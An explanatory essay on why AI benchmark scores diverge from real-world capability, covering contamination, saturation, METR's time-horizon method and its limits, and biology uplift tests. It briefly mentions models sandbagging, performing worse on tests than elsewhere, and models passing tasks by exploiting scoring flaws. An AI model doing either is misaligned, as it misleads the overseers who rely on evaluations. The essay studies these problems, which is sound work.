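# The measurement gap in assessing AI capability and its consequences for policy

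## What the measurement gap is

The measurement gap is the difference between what tests show about an AI system and what the system can do in real conditions. Governments face this gap whenever they use test results to decide which systems to buy or restrict. Most tests consist of clear questions with answers that a computer can check, but much of the work that governments care about, whether useful or dangerous, is neither clearly defined nor checkable by a computer.

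The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives an example from medicine. In some simulated settings, AI systems that analyse clinical cases and hold diagnostic conversations reached the right diagnosis more often than human physicians, but Bengio and colleagues still judged them too unreliable and inconsistent for real clinics. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and systems have improved since, so that judgement may be out of date. Even so, high accuracy in a simulation does not show how well the same system would do on a ward.

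Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They write that many tests are old or narrow, and that some faults appear only once people use the system. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions.

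The phrase has since entered policy discussion. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a consensus that the gap needs closing, even among governments that regulate AI quite differently. People who speak of an evaluation gap mostly mean scores that overstate what a system can do. The measurement gap also includes abilities that tests fail to detect.

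### The basic terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a model that fails a task on its own may complete it with a web browser and more computing time. Capability differs from propensity, which is how a system tends to behave. A model that could write malicious code but refuses to do so still has the capability.

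A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school maths word problems. For each problem, the model gives a short answer and earns a point if the answer exactly matches the stored one.

GSM8K also illustrates *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the score. When researchers tested models on new problems of the same kind, performance dropped significantly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a likely sign that the models had seen the original problems, or something close to them, during training.

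A score can lose its meaning even if no questions leak. *Goodhart's law*, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A school judged by its exam results will drill its pupils on exam questions, and results can rise without the pupils learning much more. In AI, developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark. Over many rounds, they end up with techniques suited to that particular benchmark, which Bean and colleagues regard as another form of contamination.

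*Saturation* is the point at which leading systems score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to international law. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise.

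*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One way to check it is to compare how tests rank models, since tests of the same ability should agree more than tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did, so a good result may mostly mean that a model reasons well. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

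They found a related problem among tests of capability. Model rankings on a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks of the same kind. The labels may be imprecise, or models that are good at one may usually be good at the other. In the second case, the tests could be sound and the distinction less useful than it looks. Rankings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

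### Three kinds of ability that tests capture poorly

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out of a crowd of thousands without being able to explain how.

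In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used the idea to explain which jobs computers had changed. He argued that a programmer has to spell out every step of a task, so computers took over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, but made much less headway with work that calls for common sense or physical adaptability. Autor saw machine learning as one possible solution, since a machine might infer from examples the rules that nobody can state. Today's language models are built with machine learning, so their developers do not have to write the rules down. But a benchmark still needs written questions and an answer key, and tacit knowledge is hard to put into either.

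*Contextual capability* is the ability to do work whose right answer depends on a particular organisation, place or history. Whether a ministry should renew a supplier's contract, for example, may depend on what happened the last time the supplier missed a deadline, and on who in the ministry remembers it. Benchmark designers usually remove such detail so that every system faces the same question and outsiders can agree on the answer. Quizzes can still test some knowledge of context. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. But a quiz can cover only what its writers know and think to include, and much of what matters inside an organisation is never written down.

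A *judgement-heavy task* has no quick, agreed check of success. Choosing a research direction is a standard example, because the result may take years to arrive and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether work was done well even after it is finished, and that employers have the same trouble judging human workers. The difficulty is therefore older than AI, but AI has added a demand to express performance as a number.

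One job can require all three at once. Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives at a hospital on a Saturday evening with abdominal pain. The doctor notices from the doorway that she looks seriously ill, then feels her abdomen tighten under the hand. Textbooks describe both signs, but doctors learn to recognise them at the bedside. What to do next depends on the hospital, including whether a radiologist is in the building at the weekend, which surgeon is on call and whether intensive care has a free bed. The doctors must also decide whether to operate on someone so frail. If she dies after surgery, that does not prove the decision wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

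A medical exam might condense the same evening into a paragraph about an 84-year-old woman with a rigid abdomen, followed by a list of blood results and five possible answers. The question supplies the examination findings, leaves out the hospital setting, and uses a case on which experts agree. A model that picks the right answer has shown real medical knowledge, but its answer is weak evidence of whether it could do the rest of the doctor's work that evening.

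### How tests err in both directions

Tests most often overstate ability by leaving out what makes real use difficult. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools) wrote working code, but with faults in documentation, formatting and quality that took people considerable effort to fix before a real project could use it. The code would have passed a benchmark that only runs it. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate ability, because a model can sometimes reach the right option by a shortcut.

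Exams written for people also contain simplifications. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Testers can recreate some of the conditions in which a system will be used. Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of the healthcare company Hippocratic AI, describes an exercise in which 6,234 licensed US clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's system. According to Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in this exercise. The calls were part of the company's own safety testing, so they fall somewhere between an exam and ordinary care.

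Tests can understate a model's capability for several reasons. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can substantially raise its scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, as Bengio and colleagues show with the model s1. A tester with a small computing budget would therefore measure less capability than a well-funded user could get from the same model. Poor tools also lower scores. So can strict output formats, which 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require, because a model can lose the point for formatting even when its answer is right.

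Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Bean and colleagues describe a test in which a model's best results came from answers it produced only rarely, so a single attempt would probably have failed. A user who can make a thousand attempts and recognise the good answer can still use that capability. In some experiments, models have even performed worse on tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

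A test also hides ability when its hardest tasks are too easy for the model. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee reports that the plausible range for its time horizon then ran from 5 to 66 hours.

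A success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model that completes a task fairly, without having seen the answer, can do that task in those conditions, but a failure shows only that one attempt, with those tools and that prompt, did not work. This is why Bengio and colleagues consider it so hard to prove with confidence that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. A single test can also err in both directions. The medical exam overstates a model's ability because it leaves out the patient, and may understate it because the model can't use the reference works that any doctor would look up.

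### How well benchmark authors support their claims

The review by Bean and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on how often benchmarks have such weaknesses. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the task used to measure it, the scoring method, and the claim the article based on the result.

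Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Scoring involved exact matching against a stored answer in 81.3% and relied on it alone in 40.7%, which shows a strong leaning in the field towards tasks with short, checkable answers. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the others often cannot tell a real difference between two models from noise. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

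These figures describe what authors wrote down, so a benchmark whose authors never defended it may still be good. The reviewers also had to make some judgement calls. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A bigger limitation for policy is that the review covers only conference papers up to 2024. It can miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it does not cover the private tests that companies and government institutes run on new models, which could be better or worse. Still, academic benchmarks supply many of the scores that officials see, and for nearly half of the benchmarks in the review, the authors gave no argument that the score means what its name suggests.

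### From ability to policy decision

For each benchmark, Bean and colleagues recorded an *ability*, a *test*, a *score* and an *interpretation*. These form a chain, and a government adds the last link, a *policy decision*.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an AI system can sort emergency patients by urgency in its own hospitals, with its own staff, even on a busy night. It tests the system on a thousand written cases with an answer key, and the system scores 94%. An official reads this as "about as good as a triage nurse", and the ministry approves the system. The score may be correct and the decision still wrong, because the written cases didn't test the system under hospital conditions. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, worries that when a company announces a record score, policymakers may reasonably make a similar inference and assume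 that the system is ready for sensitive public work.

The same chain can also fail in the other direction, by understating what a model can do. A regulator wants to know whether a model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The testers give it one attempt at each task and no tools, and it scores 10%. The regulator concludes that the model is harmless and asks for no safeguards. Someone else then connects the model to the right software and lets it try all night, and under those conditions it may do much better. Waiting for a better test is also risky, because the model may be in wide use before the results arrive. Bengio and colleagues call this bind the "evidence dilemma".

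## How capability tests stop being informative as models improve

A better test helps only for a while, because models improve on the new test too. In 2019, researchers released SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, after an earlier set, GLUE, had become too easy for leading systems. Within eighteen months, systems had passed the human score on SuperGLUE as well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the same sequence in one benchmark after another and presents a set of equations to explain it.

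METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to get around the problem. It measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human, a scale with no maximum. In 2026 METR ran short of tasks that were long enough, and the time horizon began to lose precision, much as the equations predict.

### How a test loses information

Nobody can observe directly how good an AI model is, so people rely on a score. Esposito and Zhang write the score as a sum:

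*score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)*

*Bias* is a consistent difference between a model's score and its true ability. For example, a model that has memorised leaked answers scores too high every time. *Noise* is error due to chance, such as when the test happens to include a topic that suits the model. *Validity* here means how well the test separates the leading models. This is narrower than construct validity, because a test can separate models sharply and still measure the wrong ability.

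Dividing by validity magnifies the noise when a test is weak. Variance, the standard measure of spread, grows with the square of that magnification, so halving the validity quadruples the variance of the noise. Repeated testing can average out noise, but not bias.

Validity depends in turn on the individual questions:

*validity = the sum, over all questions, of weight × match × (1 − exposure)*

A question's *weight* is how much it counts. Its *match* is highest when its difficulty equals the ability of the leading models, and falls as the question gets easier or harder than that. A question that these models all get right, or all get wrong, cannot help to rank them. Its *exposure* runs from 0, if no developer has seen it, to 1, if it has leaked so widely that a right answer is no longer evidence of ability.

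Suppose a test has five questions, with difficulties from 1 to 5. None has leaked, and each has a weight of 0.2. Esposito and Zhang do not specify the shape of the match curve, so this example uses a common bell shape, exp(−x²/2), where x is the question's difficulty minus the models' ability. The table shows what happens when the leading models improve from ability 3, in the middle of the test, to ability 6, just beyond its hardest question.

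| Difficulty of question | Separating power at ability 3 | Separating power at ability 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| **Validity (sum × 0.2)** | **0.50** | **0.15** |

Validity falls by a factor of 3.3, so the variance of the noise rises by a factor of 3.3², or about 11. Regaining the old precision would require averaging the results of eleven such tests.

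The example also illustrates Esposito and Zhang's main conclusion that the hardest questions provide the test's remaining information. The hardest question supplies about 5% of the test's validity at ability 3 and about 80% at ability 6. If that question leaked completely at ability 6, validity would drop from 0.15 to 0.03. Replacing the easiest question with a new one of difficulty 6 would instead raise validity to 0.35.

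The score in the first equation has no upper limit, but a real test score cannot exceed 100%. On a saturated test such as MMLU, the leading models' scores bunch together and can look more precise than before. The growing noise therefore represents growing uncertainty about the ability behind the score, not scatter that a reader would see on a leaderboard.

The equations also leave out the effect of test length if the weights always add up to one, as they do in the example. Five hundred questions would then have the same validity as five with the same mix of difficulties. In practice, a longer test averages out more of the noise, so test designers can make up for part of the loss by writing many more questions whose difficulty is close to the models' ability.

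Esposito and Zhang also place every model and every question on a single scale, although two equally able models may fail on different questions. Desai and colleagues found that models rank similarly on reasoning tests and knowledge tests, which gives this simplification some support.

### Why new questions cost more

A test stays useful only if people keep adding hard questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost more to write, and that each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last, because fewer people can write such questions.

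A good question writer needs deep knowledge of a field, much of it tacit. In law, the writer may have to judge how an old doctrine applies to facts that no court has considered, and several experts may have to debate the answer before they agree. The writer must also know how AI models fail, or the question will contain a shortcut. Few people combine these skills, and acquiring them takes years of practice. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred of these people, because they would mostly produce easy and medium questions.

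A private producer may not pay for hard test questions even when they are worth their cost. Suppose another $1 million of question-writing would save regulators, hospitals and other users $3 million in losses from bad decisions, but the producer could earn only a fifth of that, or $600,000. It would lose $400,000, so it doesn't write the questions. In the equations, the producer receives a share α of the benefit to society and stops investing when α times the benefit of one more dollar equals a dollar. Because α is less than one, it stops while another dollar would still bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

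Companies may also pay for test questions that favour their own models. A developer gains from such a test, and gains more when regulators and customers rely on the result. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company with influence over a test does not need to alter any scores, because it can influence which topics are included, which kinds of failure are left out, and when an unflattering question is removed.

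The argument that hard questions are expensive is stronger than the evidence for it. The evidence comes from micro1, which recruits and supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Its data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

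A firm that sells expert labour benefits when customers believe that expert judgement is scarce, so these figures need independent confirmation. Higher pay for harder work suggests that costs rise with difficulty, but it does not show that they rise at an increasing rate, which the theory requires. Hourly pay also leaves out how many hours a question takes to write, and not all of micro1's tasks were benchmark questions.

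The claim of underinvestment also needs qualifying, because AI companies already pay for difficult tasks to use in training. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's work, names Scale, Mercor and Surge among the vendors and treats buying such tasks as an easy way for a company to raise its results. This market probably increases the total number of hard tasks. But a task is a poor test of a model if the company has already used it for training, and the vendors compete with testers for the same experts. Keeping test questions secret slows their leak into training data but doesn't prevent saturation.

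### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a scale that could cover both weak and strong models. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster.

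METR first hires skilled professionals, gives them largely the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and times them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). If METR has no reliable time for a task, an expert or a researcher estimates it.

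Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR staff review suspicious passes, in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring and did not do the work. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same curve:

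*80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)*

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or 3 hours. If β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, or 71 minutes. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

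Which of these figures matters depends on the use. An attacker who can try a task twenty times and needs one success may benefit a lot from a model that succeeds half the time. A hospital would want reliability far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it for the length of time the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks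 that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR anticipated the shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded METR's suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called for "much longer tasks".

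METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart that same month. In early March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with the very wide range that Lee reported. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how little room was left in the task suite. Of its 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and Cotra counted four that it solved reliably.

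In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR warned beside the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate that point, and METR has to extrapolate the curve past the longest task, which is why the interval was so wide. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, the models had moved beyond nearly all the questions. METR could still tell that Mythos Preview was strong, but not whether it was slightly or several times stronger than Opus 4.6.

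METR published results from a longer suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than anything in the original suite. In METR's update, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The exponential growth continued on work that a computer can check, but models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

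The doubling time has varied with both the period and the tasks. The last column of the table converts each figure into annual growth.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
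| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model will catch up with a suite whose longest tasks are four times its current horizon after two doublings, or a little over seven months. The suite's estimates will start to lose precision before then, because fitting the curve requires a good number of failures on long tasks.

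### What a longer suite costs

If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two human attempts at each, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. That is more than all the human timing in the original paper, and about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

Even this estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds, but only successful attempts count towards a task's time. Over half of the original tasks came from a set called HCAST. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at those tasks, and 286 succeeded. At that success rate, and if failures last as long as successes, getting two successful attempts per task would take about 6,200 hours.

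When the horizon doubles, a suite of the same size needs tasks twice as long, so the cost of timing experts on them doubles even if their hourly rate stays the same. At the rate in METR's November update, that cost would rise tenfold in a year. This supports Esposito and Zhang's assumption of accelerating costs better than the pay data do.

Testers can save money by estimating how long tasks take people instead of timing them, as METR did for most of its long tasks. METR checked such estimates against tasks that people had completed and concluded that about 80% fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task listed at 32 hours could easily take 8, which is a large error in a suite with few long tasks. Models could perhaps write some of the tests, but Newsroom America reports that METR staff found no useful evaluations among those that models designed for them in November.

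### Are the tasks realistic?

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and come with an automatic scorer. Most jobs aren't like that, so critics doubt that the time horizon is very informative about ordinary work.

METR accepts part of this. It counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or freelancer who doesn't already know the project could do it in two hours. To measure how much that knowledge matters, Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some fixes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A fix that counts as one hour on the contractors' scale might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

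Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models tested up to early 2025 did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier tasks. It is less clear whether this still holds for much longer tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times the internal figures from OpenAI and Google.

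Models can also be more capable than their horizons indicate. Cotra points to AI agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). Either project would take a person weeks or months. The agents' versions had faults, but they were better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. Both projects have very precise specifications, which may be why the agents did so well.

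The method also works less well outside software. METR researchers found that how long a video-understanding task takes a person was a poor guide to whether a model could do it. A later study found the same for a broad range of economically important tasks. An official can't assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon in software has a similar horizon in casework or nursing.

### Too few long tasks

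*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do anyway, so a company could raise its models' horizons without intending to game the measure.

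METR responded by adding tasks. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in the original suite to 2.3 times in Time Horizon 1.1. But the gain did not last, because the next model was already close to the limit of what the new suite could measure.

METR's own analysis from March 2026 shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

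The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, so it reached 50% at a longer task length than it did once those failures were removed.

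The reasonable alternatives that METR tried lowered 50% horizons for recent models by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed inside the published intervals, which is reassuring about METR's honesty but mainly reflects how wide those intervals are. METR considers that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

After a few attempts, running a model again on the same task adds little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that repeated attempts at one task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The only real remedy is to add more tasks, which is expensive.

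### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

METR's curve treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as the same increase as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They used a flexible curve, with the same shape for all the models, to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. To compare the methods, they fitted each on some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. The flexible version did better on all 12 of their measures. Its curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Elsewhere, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed.

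This most affects how older results should be read. An increase from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon was a smaller advance than the chart suggests. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

They also calculated a general ability score for each model that doesn't use the conversion into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the points on METR's chart. This suggests that the chart ranks models well even where its labels in hours and minutes are inaccurate.

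Their warning about longer tasks applies to METR's November update. Difficulty might level off again beyond 30 hours, because some long jobs consist of many similar steps. It might also rise sharply, for instance if one early mistake spoils everything that follows. The older data can't show which will happen, so a suite with longer tasks needs a new check of how difficulty changes with task length.

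### The growth rate and the absolute figure

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although many of these times rest on a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons were much less stable. If the human times are all too long or all too short, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, since the successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many professionals fail.

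The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon because a constant error in the human times doesn't affect it. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too long by the same factor, but the number of months between doublings stays the same. A rule that applies to models "above 16 hours" would therefore depend on the less reliable figure, while a plan for how often to replace a test could use the doubling time.

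Even the growth rate depends on the tasks in the suite. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler found. The two calculations did not use exactly the same models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

An error that grows with task length would also distort the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and asked METR for the data to check. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If a typical professional would have needed 16 hours for the tasks that METR's strongest professionals finished in 8, the true rise is from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, or one every three months.

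## Hands-on skill that written questions miss

METR's tasks all take place on a computer. In a biology laboratory, a person can know every step of a procedure and still spoil the sample, so a written test may be a poor measure of who could do the work. Researchers have run both written tests and physical trials in biology. In early 2025, the best language model outscored most experts on written questions about practical virology. That summer, novices used similar models in a laboratory, but the models made no detectable difference to how many of them finished the work.

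### Why know-how stays unspoken

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides Polanyi's tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from explaining it. He came to the subject through a 1974 study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational, and they could have written it down, at least a piece at a time.

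*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle put this into words too, although reading the explanation won't give anyone the ability to balance.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge how much variation in the bread is acceptable, because that standard comes from the people who make and eat it. Collins sees no way to spell out such knowledge through gradual progress from what we know now, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

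| Kind | Example in a laboratory | Test that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A common fault that experienced staff recognise but no manual mentions | A question set, if the writer thinks to ask about it |
| Somatic | Moving tiny volumes of liquid accurately | A physical trial |
| Collective | A sense of when colleagues will accept a result as good enough | A long placement in a working team, whose members judge the work |

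*Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) keeps the relational category but disputes its definition and name. The bigger difficulty for testing is that all three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. A novice whose experiment fails often can't tell whether the cause was a missing fact, clumsy technique or a poor sense of what counts as success.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years of experience. This grouping doesn't match Collins's categories, since some bodily skills come quickly and some knowledge that an expert could write down takes a career to collect. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio,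 a biosecurity organisation, and worry that officials who treat all these skills as one barrier will overestimate the protection it gives.

### Practical know-how as a question set

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio staff and others released in 2025, was an attempt to test practical know-how through questions. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. In the version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image as well as text.

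*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand attempts. Someone who judges each statement correctly nine times in ten would get only about 35% of ten-statement questions right. A high score is therefore hard to reach by luck, but someone who knows a good deal can still score low.

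The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities. This is strong evidence that o3 had practical knowledge, but weaker evidence that it would outperform a virologist at work, who can ask a colleague, look at the sample again or repeat part of the experiment. The ban on colleagues is especially important because most relational knowledge spreads through conversation.

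More realistic questions have proved harder for models. *LABBench2* (2026) revised an earlier set of biology questions so that models had to write their own answers and, in some tasks, find the relevant material themselves. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model and the type of task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that the tidy images in scientific papers leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

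None of these scores measures how much a model helps a person. That requires an uplift study, an experiment that compares people's performance with and without AI help. Zhang and colleagues ran one on written and computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT, with 57 novices who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

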